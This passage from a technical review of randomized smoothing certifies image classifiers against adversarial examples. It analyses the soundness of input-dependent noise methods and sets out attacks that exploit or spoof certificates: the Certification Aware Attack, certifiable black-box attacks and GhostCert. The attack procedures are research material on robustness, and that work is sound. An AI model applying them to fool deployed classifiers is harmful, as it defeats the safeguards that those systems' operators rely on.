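‖δ + μ(x + δ) − μ(x)‖ < R

where R is the radius from the formula. If the mean map changes by at most K for each unit of change in the image, a valid radius is R/(1 + K). Hong and Hong's formula has no such correction.

The two photographs are 0.7 apart, but their claimed radii add up to 1.7, which is impossible for valid certificates of a single classifier with different labels at the two points. The rejection rule fails too. With a threshold of 0.5, an attacker should need a change of at least 1.0 to turn an accepted cat into an accepted dog, but here 0.7 is enough.

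### How much the noise level can vary

Fitting noise to the input is still useful because images tolerate different amounts of it. An image near the decision boundary keeps its label only if the noise is small, while an image far from the boundary can tolerate more noise and get a larger radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work by Anderson and Sojoudi, who argue that smoothing designed around the data must use noise that depends on the input and has a non-zero mean.

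In *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann worked out how the radius theorem changes when σ varies from image to image but the noise stays isotropic with a mean of zero. If the noise level at the certified image, σ₀, equals the level at the changed image, σ₁, the worst-case classifier has the usual flat boundary. If they differ, the boundary is a sphere, and the worst-case classifier assigns the wrong label inside it when σ₁ is smaller and outside it when σ₁ is larger.

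In high dimensions, a small difference between σ₀ and σ₁ can defeat the certificate even if the image doesn't change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise with σ = 1 has a typical length of about 55.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. At σ = 0.95, the typical length is 52.7. A base classifier that returns "dog" if the noise is shorter than 53.2 and "cat" otherwise would return "cat" for 99.9% of the noisy copies at σ = 1, and the formula would give a radius of about 3.1. At σ = 0.95, it would return "dog" for about 80% of the copies of the same image.

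Súkeník and colleagues calculated how far σ₁ can fall below σ₀ before certification becomes impossible. These are the smallest ratios σ₁/σ₀ that their theorem leaves open:

| Winner's share pA | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| 0.99993 | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.993 |

On ImageNet, a 1% drop in the noise level is therefore too large to certify, even after a unanimous vote. A real network may still give both images the same label, but the defender can't prove it from pA. The table shows the best case, because it assumes that the image hasn't moved. At a useful distance, σ₀ and σ₁ must be even closer.

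They also give a counterexample that doesn't depend on high dimensions. Suppose inputs are two-dimensional, and the base classifier returns class 1 within distance 1 of the origin and class 0 elsewhere. A defender who picks σ to maximize the claimed radius will choose a very large σ at the point (50, 0). For example, σ = 20 gives a radius of about 77 for class 0, which is large enough to include the origin. But at the origin, the same search, started at σ = 0.25, shrinks the noise and returns class 1.

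Súkeník and colleagues do offer a valid method, which requires that σ(x) change by at most a factor of e^(r·d) between two images a distance d apart. To certify a radius, the defender checks the worst case for the lowest and highest noise levels this limit allows at each distance. Their experiments used r = 0.01 and r = 0.02, so the noise level could change by only about 1% or 2% over a distance of 1. Images far from their nearest neighbours in the training set got more noise.

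On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, certified accuracy improved modestly at low noise levels and generally fell at σ = 0.5. Numerical problems ruled out testing on ImageNet. They also prove that a valid radius of this kind can never exceed the standard formula's radius for the same σ₀ and pA. In a 2025 CIFAR-10 comparison by Hong and colleagues, this method has a certified accuracy of 18% at a radius of 1.0, compared with 22% for Cohen and colleagues' method and 77% for Hong and colleagues' own per-input noise. Because the gap is so wide, it matters whether the 77% measures the same thing as the other two figures.

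### Storing earlier certificates

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, searched for the σ that gives each test image the largest radius. They acknowledge that the existing theorems don't directly certify the resulting classifier, and they repair it with a memory of earlier certificates. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, extended the method to anisotropic noise, choosing a separate noise level for each pixel value to maximize the volume of the certified region. They write that the classifier for any one choice of noise is robust, but that the combined classifier, which chooses new noise for each input, is "not necessarily sound". Their memory works like this:

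1. Choose the noise for the new image, then compute its label and certified region.
2. If the image lies inside a stored region with a different label, abstain.
3. If its region overlaps a stored region with a different label, shrink the new region until they no longer touch.
4. Store the image, its label and its region, and return the answer.

No later answer can now contradict a stored certificate. But the guarantee is weaker than the usual one, because the classifier may abstain on an image inside a certified region instead of returning the certified label. The defender also has to compare each new image with everything in the memory, so the computation per image grows with use. Eiras and colleagues suggest ANCER for offline work where speed isn't critical.

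They report that no test image fell inside a stored region with a different label. Súkeník and colleagues argue that such evidence is weak, because test images are so far apart that one could give every image in the CIFAR-10 test set a radius of 4 or 5, without any justification, and probably still see no overlaps. The radius formula assumes constant noise, and once the memory provides the guarantee, there is no particular reason to think the formula is right. They also point out that two phones running the same classifier would have to share one memory. Otherwise, an adversarial example on one phone could lie inside a region that the other had certified.

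The memory also makes answers depend on the order in which images arrive. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge this and report worst-case figures in which the classifier abstains whenever two regions overlap. Súkeník and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit the order. Neither group tested what happens when an attacked image arrives before the clean one, but we can infer it from the procedure. The memory accepts any certified regions, so we can apply it to the two photographs from the linear example:

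- If the clean photograph arrives first, the memory stores "cat" with a radius of 1.1. The attacked photograph is 0.7 away and would get the label "dog", so the classifier abstains. The attack fails.
- If the attacked photograph arrives first, the memory stores "dog" with a radius of 0.6. The clean photograph lies just outside that region. It still gets the label "cat", but its radius shrinks from 1.1 to 0.1.

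If the region around the attacked photograph were slightly larger, it would contain the clean one, and ANCER would abstain on the clean photograph. The version by Alfarra and colleagues, as Súkeník and colleagues describe it, would instead assign the clean photograph the stored label, so an unaltered cat would be classified as a dog. The memory enforces consistency with whichever image came first. In an ordinary pre-perturbation attack, the system never receives the clean image, so no conflict arises.

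### UCAN's change of variables

UCAN, the 2025 method of Hong and colleagues, drops the memory. Its main theorem converts any certificate for isotropic noise into one for anisotropic noise. Let ε be the isotropic noise, Σ an invertible matrix that rescales it and μ a mean shift. The noisy copies of x are

Y = x + Σε + μ

For independent noise in each pixel, Σ is diagonal and its entries are the σᵢ. The proof rewrites these copies as a stretched and shifted version of ordinary noisy copies. With μ′ = μ + x − Σx,

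Y = Σ(x + ε) + μ′

Now let h(z) = Σz + μ′, and define a new base classifier f′(z) = f(h(z)). Running f′ on x + ε gives the same votes as running f on Y, so the isotropic theorem applies to f′ and gives a radius R. A change δ in the input of f′ becomes a change δ′ = Σδ in the input of f, because

f′(x + δ + ε) = f(Y + Σδ)

The label is therefore stable for every δ′ with ‖Σ⁻¹δ′‖ < R. For Gaussian noise and the l2 norm, this region is the ellipsoid Hong and Hong derived in 2022. The new proof is shorter and also covers other noise distributions and norms, such as Laplace noise and the l1 norm.

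The argument is valid if Σ and μ stay fixed. If they change with the image, h changes too, and applying the isotropic theorem would mean comparing two different base classifiers. Hong and colleagues' separate proof for per-input noise omits the x − Σx term from μ′. Restoring that term corrects the algebra, but the proof still requires fixed noise.

They propose three ways to choose the noise:

- Pattern-wise noise follows a fixed formula, with less noise in the centre of the image, where the object usually is, and more towards the edges. Its mean is zero.
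- Dataset-wise noise comes from a small network whose input is a constant. It learns a single mean map and a single variance map for the whole dataset.
- Certification-wise noise comes from two small networks that run on each image. The first computes the mean map from x, and the second computes the variance map from x + μ.

The pattern-wise and dataset-wise versions give every image the same noise, so the defender has one fixed smoothed classifier and its certificates are sound. An attacker can still get a certificate for a wrong label by moving an image far enough into the wrong region, as with isotropic noise. Neither version increases the certified radius much. Dataset-wise noise improves certified accuracy modestly, while pattern-wise noise improves it slightly at best and lowers it on CIFAR-10. The large gains come from the certification-wise version, which is also the only one whose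 soundness is in doubt.

### The clean-input assumption

Hong and colleagues argue that certification-wise noise is sound because the generator computes it from the clean input and the same noise then applies to every perturbed version. They say this removes the need for a memory.

They have a point, since a certificate always describes a region around some chosen input. If we choose a clean image x, fix its maps and ask what the resulting smoothed classifier would return nearby, their theorem gives a correct answer. ANCER agrees with that much.

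When deployed, UCAN's prediction algorithm takes an image, generates the noise from it and then counts the votes. If it receives an altered image x′, it generates the noise from x′, the only image available. The certificate at x describes a classifier with the noise of x, but the defender returns the label from a classifier with the noise of x′. To reuse the clean noise, the defender would have to recognise which clean image x′ came from and look up its stored noise maps. A defender who could do that could also look up the clean image's label.

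Under a pre-perturbation attack, the certificate is centred on x′ and uses maps that the attacker has influenced. It still holds for the classifier with those maps fixed, but it doesn't establish what label the clean image would have received with its own maps. Ordinary smoothing gives both images the same label if the attacker's change is smaller than the certified radius, but certification-wise noise doesn't guarantee this.

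The claimed radius can then have little to do with resistance to attack. As an extreme case, suppose the generator contains an ordinary, undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. The generator has a fixed pattern for each of the ten classes that raises or lowers every pixel value by 0.2, and its mean map is the pattern for the class this classifier predicts. Each pattern has a length of about 11. At σ = 1, a base classifier could easily learn to recognize the pattern despite the noise and return the matching label, so the votes would be practically unanimous. The procedure would report the maximum radius of 3.8 for every image. If the undefended classifier is 95% accurate on clean images, the certified accuracy at 3.8 would also be 95%.

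All of these certificates satisfy the theorem, because the cat pattern stays in place if the maps stay fixed. But if an attacker fools the undefended classifier with a tiny change, the input gets the dog pattern, the label "dog" and a radius of 3.8.

Nothing suggests that Hong and colleagues built such a system, and their generators are probably too small to classify images this well on their own. But their training rewards any shift that helps the base classifier find the right label, and their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls surprisingly slowly, from 85% at a radius of 0 to 65% at 2.25. Some of that accuracy may come from information the generator adds to the image before the vote, so their figures shouldn't be compared directly with those for isotropic noise, where the radius covers the labels that the deployed classifier returns.

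An easy test of soundness is to take a clean image with a claimed radius of, say, 2.0, and search within that distance for an image that UCAN's prediction algorithm labels differently, running the generator at every step. If the method is sound, the search should almost never succeed. Hong and colleagues certified only clean test images, so their experiments couldn't have revealed a failure of soundness.

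### What a mean map might do to an attacked image

Hong and Hong expect the mean map to move attacked images back towards their original class, but nobody has tested whether it does this or moves them further into the wrong class. The discussion below is inference.

Noise fitted to an attacked input could help the attack, because the generator and the base classifier train together on the same images and so probably rely on many of the same features. A change that makes a cat look like a dog to the base classifier may then also produce a mean map suited to dogs, which would give the wrong label more votes and a larger radius. The mean shifts in UCAN's per-input noise are also large enough to do damage. A shift of 0.2 in every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 11. If an attack changed the shift by a third of that length in the wrong direction, this by itself would move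 the noisy copies by about 3.7, nearly the largest radius that the procedure can return at σ = 1.

The mean map could also help. If it depends mostly on features that the attacker doesn't change, such as the overall shape of the animal, the attacked image would get nearly the same shift as the clean one. In the linear example, that shift would move the photograph from 0.1 inside "dog" back to 0.4 inside "cat".

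The 2022 test is inconclusive because its attack may have been designed without accounting for the generator. A better experiment would certify each attacked image twice, once with the mean map generated for it and once with the map generated for the clean image. If the wrong label's radius is larger with the attacked image's map, the generator is helping the attacker.

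## Attacks that use certificates, and the proposal to keep certificates secret

Certificates, like noise generators, can help an attacker. If a smoothed classifier certifies a cat photograph with a radius of 0.6, an attacker who sees the certificate knows that no change smaller than 0.6 will change the label, and can skip those changes. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build the Certification Aware Attack. They conclude that publishing certificates can make a model less secure and that defenders should keep them secret.

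### The Certification Aware Attack

The attack looks for the shortest change that produces a wrong label. The shortest possible one ends exactly on the boundary between two labels, where the certified radius is zero, and Cullen and colleagues expect that a real system would flag such an input for inspection. They therefore look for what they call a "confident" adversarial example, which has to meet two conditions:

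- The smoothed classifier gives the attacked image x' a different label from the clean image x.
- At x', the lower confidence bound on the winning label's probability is higher than the upper bound on the runner-up's.

By the full radius formula, the second condition means that x' has a certified radius above zero. Any such radius will do, however small, whereas the Shadow Attack seeks a large radius and accepts a long change to get it. (Cullen and colleagues write that only Cohen and colleagues had previously attacked certified models in use, which overlooks the Shadow Attack.)

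The attacker knows the network and σ. The attacker replaces each copy's all-or-nothing vote with a smooth approximation, called a Gumbel-softmax, so that the vote has a useful gradient.

In the first stage, the attacker computes the gradient of the gap between the two leading labels' vote shares, and moves the image in the direction that closes the gap fastest. The length of the step is

r · (1 + δ)

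where r is the certified radius at the current image and δ is a small margin between 0.01 and 0.1. A shorter step would be wasted, because the label cannot change within r. The attacker also remembers the certified regions around all earlier points and chooses a step that leaves every one of them. Leaving these regions is necessary for an attack but doesn't guarantee a wrong label, so the attacker may need several steps. A preset minimum and maximum limit the length of each one.

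The second stage begins once the label has flipped. The certificate at the current image now covers the wrong label, so every image within r of it is also an adversarial example. The attacker moves straight back towards the clean image by r · (1 − δ), computes a new certificate there and repeats. (The printed formula for this step has the wrong sign and would move the image away from the clean one.)

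For example, suppose the boundary is 1.0 away from a clean cat photograph, and the certified radius is always 60% of the true distance to the boundary. The margin δ and the minimum step in the first stage are both 0.1.

| Distance from the clean image | Label | Certified radius | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cat | 0.60 | 0.66 forward |
| 0.66 | cat | 0.20 | 0.22 forward |
| 0.88 | cat | 0.07 | 0.10 forward (the minimum) |
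| 0.98 | cat | 0.01 | 0.10 forward (the minimum) |
| 1.08 | dog | 0.05 | 0.04 back |
| 1.04 | dog | 0.02 | 0.02 back |
| 1.02 | dog | 0.01 | stop |

The attacker crosses the boundary in four steps, with a total change within 0.02 of the shortest possible. With fixed steps of 0.1, crossing would take about eleven steps and a total change of 1.1. For a linear classifier, the radius is the exact distance to the boundary, so a single step would be enough.

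### How much shorter the changes are

Cullen and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all based on ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network. They compared their attack with PGD; with Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which are designed to find short changes; and with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. They tried many settings for PGD, Carlini–Wagner and their own attack. Among the settings with a success rate above 90%, they kept the ones that gave the shortest changes relative to the certified radius. If no setting reached 90%, they kept the one with the highest success rate.

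PGD was the only serious competitor. Carlini–Wagner's median change on ImageNet had a length of about 33, which suggests poor settings. The next table compares the new attack with PGD. "Shortest" is the share of attacked images for which a method found the shortest change of all the methods.

| Images | σ | Success, new attack | Success, PGD | Shortest, new attack | Shortest, PGD | Median length, new attack | Median length, PGD |
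|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 91% | 73% | 19% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 99% | 97% | 3% | 2.23 | 2.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 87% | 4% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 92% | 3% | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 84% | 13% | 1.14 | 2.05 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 63% | 35% | 1.43 | 3.42 |

Cullen and colleagues say that their attack produces smaller adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks, and that the median change is more than 10% smaller. It isn't clear how the 74% follows from the table, but the new attack clearly finds smaller changes than PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It is also faster, taking 0.53 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, compared with 2.17 for PGD, and 4.5 seconds instead of 51 for an ImageNet image.

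On ImageNet, the medians make the new attack look better than it is because they cover only successful attacks. The new attack failed on 37% of images at σ = 0.5 and 48% at σ = 1.0, probably the harder ones. Comparing each change with the clean image's own certified radius is fairer. At σ = 0.5, the median change was 2.27 times the radius for the new attack and 3.11 times for PGD. At σ = 1.0, the figures were 2.57 and 2.88. By this measure, the new attack's changes are 27% and 11% shorter than PGD's, compared with 44% and 58% by the raw medians.

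We also can't tell how much of the gain comes from the certificates. As Cullen and colleagues describe it, PGD takes steps of a fixed length and has no second stage. But an attacker could follow PGD with a binary search along the line back to the clean image, checking only the label. That would shorten PGD's changes without any certificates, so comparing the certificate-based attack with this version would show what the certificates add.

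The attack probably depends on reasonably large certificates. Cullen and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, which is meant to increase certified radii. In their tests, it produced radii about ten times smaller than those of their other networks. On the MACER networks at σ = 1.0, the new attack succeeded on 59% of images and PGD on 98%, and PGD's changes were much smaller relative to the certified radius. In a small test on MNIST with interval bound propagation, which uses no noise, the new attack did better than PGD.

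The wrong label's certificate is usually small. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the median change was 56% longer than the clean image's certified radius. Certified regions with different labels cannot overlap, so in a typical case the wrong label's radius was at most 56% of the clean one. The second stage shrinks it further. A defender who rejects small radii would therefore catch many of these attacks, but the attacker could end the second stage when the radius falls to the defender's threshold.

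### When the attacker doesn't know σ

An attacker who can see the vote shares but not σ can guess σ. The certified radius is proportional to σ, so an attacker who guesses 1.5 when the true value is 1.0 will compute radii that are 50% too large. Cullen and colleagues tested such guesses on CIFAR-10 classifiers with a true σ of 1.0. The attack worked about equally well for a range of guesses, and overestimating σ by 50% made the attack's changes to the images smaller in some settings.

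This makes sense because the attack uses the radius only to choose the length of its steps. An overestimate makes the first-stage steps longer, and they still leave the certified region. In the second stage, a step that is too long can move the image back across the boundary, but the algorithm keeps the last successful adversarial example. σ also isn't hard to guess, since researchers mostly use a few standard values such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

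### Proving that an attack works

Attackers can also use certification to construct Provably Robust Adversarial Examples, which Dimitrov and colleagues define as boxes of images that the base network provably mislabels (see the worked example). This method uses the middle of a box and measures success by the certified radius there, whereas the Certification Aware Attack moves back to the edge of the wrong region.

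On their largest CIFAR-10 network, Dimitrov and colleagues found boxes containing about 10^573 images in roughly two minutes each. The boxes are smaller than that number suggests, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and 10^573 images corresponds to an average of only about 1.5 possible brightness levels per value. Even so, the middle of a box had a larger wrong-label radius than nearly all of the PGD examples used to build it. For 95% of those examples, the radius was less than 37% to 61% of the middle's, depending on the network.

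These wrong-label radii were small in absolute terms. Dimitrov and colleagues excluded images where the permitted change exceeded the clean certified radius by more than 33%, so the non-overlap inequality limits the wrong label's radius to a third of the clean one. The proof also covers only the base network, so it doesn't guarantee that the smoothed classifier will certify the wrong label.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, apply the smoothing theorem itself to the attack. Their attacker sees only the labels that a model returns, and looks for a cloud of adversarial images instead of a single one. The cloud has a centre x' and Gaussian noise around it, and the model must mislabel a random image from the cloud with at least a chosen probability p. The method works like this:

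1. Find a centre for which the model mislabels most noisy copies, for example by starting from a random image and searching back towards the clean one.
2. Submit a batch of noisy copies, count the wrong labels and compute a lower confidence bound q on their share.
3. Move the centre towards the clean image by a distance of at most σ · (Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(p)).
4. Repeat until q is close to p.

The formula in step 3 comes from the same argument as the defender's radius, with "any wrong label" in place of the winning label. With σ = 0.25, q = 0.99 and p = 0.9, the attacker can move the centre by 0.26 and still be sure that at least 90% of the cloud gets a wrong label. Once the search ends, the attacker can draw as many new adversarial images as they like without testing them on the model.

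The random queries also get past defences that look for suspicious patterns. Blacklight, a detector that compares incoming queries with one another, caught nearly every run of the earlier attacks on ImageNet but no runs of this one. When the defender added a little noise to each input, the average success rate of earlier attacks on ImageNet fell from 69% to 25%, while this attack still succeeded 99% of the time. In these tests p was only 10%, so the guarantee was weak, but the attacker could keep drawing images until one worked.

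Networks trained for randomized smoothing were much harder to attack. Hong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with p = 90% and an attack noise of σ = 0.25:

| Noise level in the defender's training | Images with a guaranteed attack | Average distance from the clean image to the centre | Average number of query batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.2% | 2.3 | 14 |
| 0.12 | 88.4% | 6.7 | 24 |
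| 0.25 | 87.2% | 11.8 | 34 |
| 0.50 | 90.6% | 10.1 | 30 |

The attack still succeeded on nearly as many images, but with much larger changes. A distance of 11.8 on a CIFAR-10 image equals shifting every colour value by about 54 brightness steps, and each image drawn from the cloud also has visible noise. At σ = 0.25 the largest certified radius is about 0.95, so these changes are far larger than any that a certificate covers.

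Hong and colleagues conclude that smoothing with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of at most 12.8%, because the attack is guaranteed for the other 87.2% of images. This can't be the usual certified accuracy, which is measured on clean images and is much higher. They tested the noise-trained network without the vote, but their conclusion does hold if the attacker submits the centre x' and the defender adds noise with the same σ. The defender then samples from the same distribution as the attacker, and at least 90% of the copies get a wrong label. If those copies all get the same wrong label, the defender issues a certificate for it with a radius of about 0.32 or more. If the votes are split among several wrong labels, the defender may abstain.

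### Keeping certificates secret

Cullen and colleagues argue that the only appropriate defence against their attack is to treat certificates as highly confidential. The vote shares must also be secret, since anyone who knows them and σ can compute the radius. The system would return only a label. Cullen and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could still train a substitute model, but expect that needing one would make an attack much more difficult and resource-intensive. They leave tests of the idea to future work.

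Keeping certificates secret does not stop an attacker who has the network's weights, because that attacker can run the certification procedure themselves. *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (2023) describes an attack on networks that label every pixel of an image separately. The attacker uses randomized smoothing to compute a certified radius for each pixel, then gives more weight in the loss to pixels with small radii because their labels are easier to change. Secrecy can therefore help only if the weights are also secret, but most of this field assumes a white-box setting, in which the attacker has the weights.

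An attacker who can only submit images and read labels is in a weaker position. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) point out in *PopSkipJump* that if a classifier's answers are random, repeating a query reveals the probability of each answer to any precision. If the defender labels a single noisy copy per query, these probabilities are the vote shares that the defender wants to hide.

A majority vote reveals less. Suppose there are two labels and the defender takes a vote over 101 noisy copies. A label whose true share is 0.55 wins about 84% of the time, and an attacker who submits the image 1,000 times can estimate the share to within about half a percentage point. But a label whose true share is 0.9 practically always wins, so the attacker learns only that the share is well above one half. With the 100,000 copies normally used for certification, the answer varies only when the share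 is within about half a percentage point of 0.5, so repeated queries reveal almost nothing about the radius of an image that isn't very close to the boundary.

However, the attacker may not need the radius, because a stable label makes it easy to find the boundary by binary search. If the attacker has any image with a wrong label at a distance of 2 from the clean one, ten queries locate a boundary crossing on the line between them to within 0.002. This achieves the same result as the Certification Aware Attack's second stage, without a certificate. Finding a good direction takes more queries, since the attacker has to estimate the slope of the boundary from many nearby points.

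Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, ran three label-only attacks of this type on 200 ImageNet images, with up to 2,000 queries per image. The changes they found were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. In the white-box experiments of Cullen and colleagues, the typical change on ImageNet was only 2.3 to 2.6 times the radius. This suggests that hiding everything except the label makes an attack considerably harder, at least for an attacker with limited queries. However, the two results aren't directly comparable, because Maho and colleagues used much lower noise levels, which shrink the radii and inflate the ratio.

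Maho and colleagues also found that the attacks did worse when the defender used fewer noisy copies. With fewer copies, the labels near the boundary are more random, and a wrong answer sends the binary search in the wrong direction. To overcome this, PopSkipJump models how the label probabilities change along the search line, estimates the randomness and makes more queries where the answers are less reliable. On MNIST, randomly changing 5% of the answers more than tripled the length of the perturbations found by the attack PopSkipJump is based on, but had no effect on the length of those PopSkipJump found. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that several randomized defences offered almost no extra protection against PopSkipJump.

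A defender who uses few copies therefore blurs the boundary but leaks the vote shares to anyone who repeats a query. Using many copies hides the vote shares but leaves the boundary sharp, and useful certificates require many copies.

Keeping certificates secret also conflicts with using them. If the system rejects inputs whose radius is below some threshold, each acceptance tells an attacker that the radius is at least that large. The attacker can then search for an image with a wrong label that the system only just accepts, even if the system never displays a radius. A defender can avoid this leak by accepting every input at first and reviewing suspicious ones later, but that only works if a delayed response is good enough.

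### Whether a certificate provides security

In their June 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues broaden the argument from secrecy to what certificates mean. They argue that the certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest change of label, although researchers often describe it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two descriptions agree if the input is clean and correctly labelled. If someone has already attacked the input, the nearest input with a different label may have the correct label or another wrong one.

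To illustrate why a certificate can't reveal an attack, Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that returns the same label for every input, always with probability 0.75. At σ = 0.5, the short radius formula gives every input a certified radius of 0.34. All the certificates are valid because the label never changes, but they are useless for judging whether a label is right.

The paper acknowledges that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they are often close to a boundary, but calls this a heuristic with no theoretical backing. That is slightly too harsh, because the non-overlap inequality limits the wrong label's radius when the change is short. The heuristic does fail for long changes, as the Shadow Attack showed on CIFAR-10.

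Cullen and colleagues think the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a defender can act on. However, *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) shows that someone who tampers with a network's training can plant a hidden trigger that makes the certifier abstain on demand. If a human reviewer handles every abstention, the attacker can overwhelm the reviewer, so the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load.

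The position paper also warns about relying on a certificate in the wrong norm. An l2 radius of r guarantees protection against l-infinity changes only up to r/√d, where d is the number of colour values. For an ImageNet image with an l2 radius of 1.0, the l-infinity limit is about 0.0026, which is less than one brightness step.

Cullen and colleagues recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also want the code that computes certificates to be open, so others can audit it. The two recommendations are compatible as long as the weights stay private.

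Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate improves security even if the protection is incomplete, but they argue that the word "guarantee" creates a false sense of safety, which may lead people to neglect other precautions. They call the likely result "security theater". They also consider the objection that certificates are still a research tool for technical users, who can be expected to understand their limits. They reply that other people in an organisation will rely on the results without knowing the details.

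The case for partial protection is stronger than the paper suggests. If something keeps an attacker's changes smaller than the certified radius, the radius theorem guarantees that they won't alter the label.

Publishing certificates also seems to help attackers less than smoothing hinders them. On CIFAR-10, the Certification Aware Attack needed a median change roughly 10% smaller than PGD did. In tests of the certifiable black-box attack, training with noise made the attacker move the centre up to five times as far. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ, but it gives no reason to think that a smoothed classifier with public certificates is easier to attack than an ordinary network. The claim that certificates do more harm than good therefore depends mainly on how people behave when they trust them. On this, the position paper cites only research on users of differential privacy,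 a method for protecting personal data, and calls for similar studies of certificates.

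## GhostCert against a single model, an ensemble and a diffusion denoiser

In the two cases with known lengths, the Shadow Attack of Ghiasi and colleagues made changes seven to nine times as long as its spoofed certificates required. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo and colleagues ask whether a much smaller change would work. Their attack, GhostCert, strictly limits the l2 norm of the change and alters only the parts of the image that most influence the classifier. They tested it on ImageNet against an ordinary smoothed network and two stronger defences.

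### How GhostCert works

The attacker knows the whole model and σ, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map, which scores each pixel from 0 to 1 by its influence on the classifier's decision.
2. Divide the image into segments with Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines objects and their parts. Ignore segments of 300 pixels or fewer, and treat all pixels outside the segments as one more segment.
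3. Score the segments by saliency and keep the best five. Together they form the mask.
4. Search for a change inside the mask, no longer than a fixed budget, that makes the classifier mislabel noisy copies of the image.

The score of a segment is

(saliency inside the segment) / (area of the segment + saliency of the whole image)

Suppose the saliency of a dog photograph adds up to 10,000. The dog's head covers 5,000 pixels with an average saliency of 0.8, and the lawn covers 40,000 pixels with an average of 0.1. Each region contains 4,000 units of saliency, or 40% of the total, but the head scores 0.27 and the lawn 0.08 because the head's average is higher. A saliency map alone would give blurry patches that cut across objects. Vo and colleagues expect a change that stops at natural edges to look less artificial.

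In step 4, the attacker searches for the change δ that maximizes

Σ L( f(x + εᵢ + m·δ), y )

where m is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, y is the right label and the εᵢ are noise samples. For a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen wrong label, the attacker minimizes the loss for that label instead. The untargeted version adds up the separate losses of the noisy copies, as Cohen and colleagues did in 2019, so it can favour a change that leaves the vote intact.

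After every step, the printed algorithm rescales the perturbation to the full budget, so GhostCert doesn't look for the smallest perturbation that works. The listed step size is only 0.0001, while the budgets run from 2 to 10. With these settings, the algorithm would scale the first gradient to the full budget and then barely change its direction, even over 1,000 further steps. That is close to a one-step attack, which would be unlikely to produce the strong results below, so the experiments probably used other settings.

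The mask can't make the best possible attack stronger, since an attacker without a mask could choose the same change. It could make the search easier, though. The extended version of the GhostCert paper compares different masks on 20 images, using the ensemble described below with σ = 0.5 and a budget of 10:

| Where the attack may alter the image | Success, any wrong label | Success, chosen wrong label |
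|---|---|---|
| Five most salient segments | 90% | 30% |
| Five random segments | 45% | 0% |
| A random half of the pixels | 90% | 5% |

Salient segments are clearly better than random ones. But the comparison doesn't include perturbing the whole image, so it doesn't show that a mask is better than no mask. The gap between 30% and 5% is also only five of the 20 images.

### The ensemble

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single base network with an ensemble of networks that differ only in their random training seed. For each noisy copy, the ensemble averages the networks' output scores and returns the label with the highest average. The ensemble acts as the base classifier, so the radius theorem applies unchanged.

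Averaging helps because the networks react differently to the same noise, and some of their errors cancel. Consider the gap between the scores of the two leading labels, which varies from one noisy copy to the next. If the networks' errors have correlation ζ, an ensemble of k networks multiplies the variance of that gap by

(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

With three networks and ζ = 0.4, the factor is 0.6, which cuts the standard deviation by 23%. If the gap follows a bell curve and one network's average lead is one standard deviation, the ensemble raises the winner's share of the vote from 84% to 90% and the certified radius by 29%. Extra sampling can't raise the winner's share, since it only measures that share more precisely. In one example from Horváth and colleagues, 50 networks increased the expected radius by 191%, while 50 times as many noisy copies for a single network increased it by 28%.

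Vo and colleagues attacked an ensemble of three networks trained with consistency training, which penalizes a network for giving different predictions on noisy copies of the same image. Horváth and colleagues tested such an ensemble on ImageNet at σ = 1.0 and found a certified accuracy of 28.6% at a radius of 2.0, compared with 19.4% for a single network trained only on noisy images.

If an attacker has changed the image so that a wrong label leads on average, the ensemble can increase that label's share and certified radius, because this effect does not depend on the leading label being correct.

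### DensePure

Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean image from a noisy one, in front of an ordinary classifier. The classifier then receives images much like its training images. The two networks together form the base classifier, so the theorem still applies.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, use a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. DensePure handles each noisy copy like this:

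1. Find the stage of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ, and start there.
2. Run the rest of the process 40 times with different random seeds, using ten steps each time.
3. Classify the 40 reconstructed images and return the most common label. This counts as one vote in the smoothed classifier.

That takes 400 denoising steps per noisy copy, or 400,000 for a certificate from 1,000 copies. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the high cost.

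They also prove why denoising should help. If a perfect diffusion model starts from an altered image x', the probability that it reconstructs an image x is proportional to

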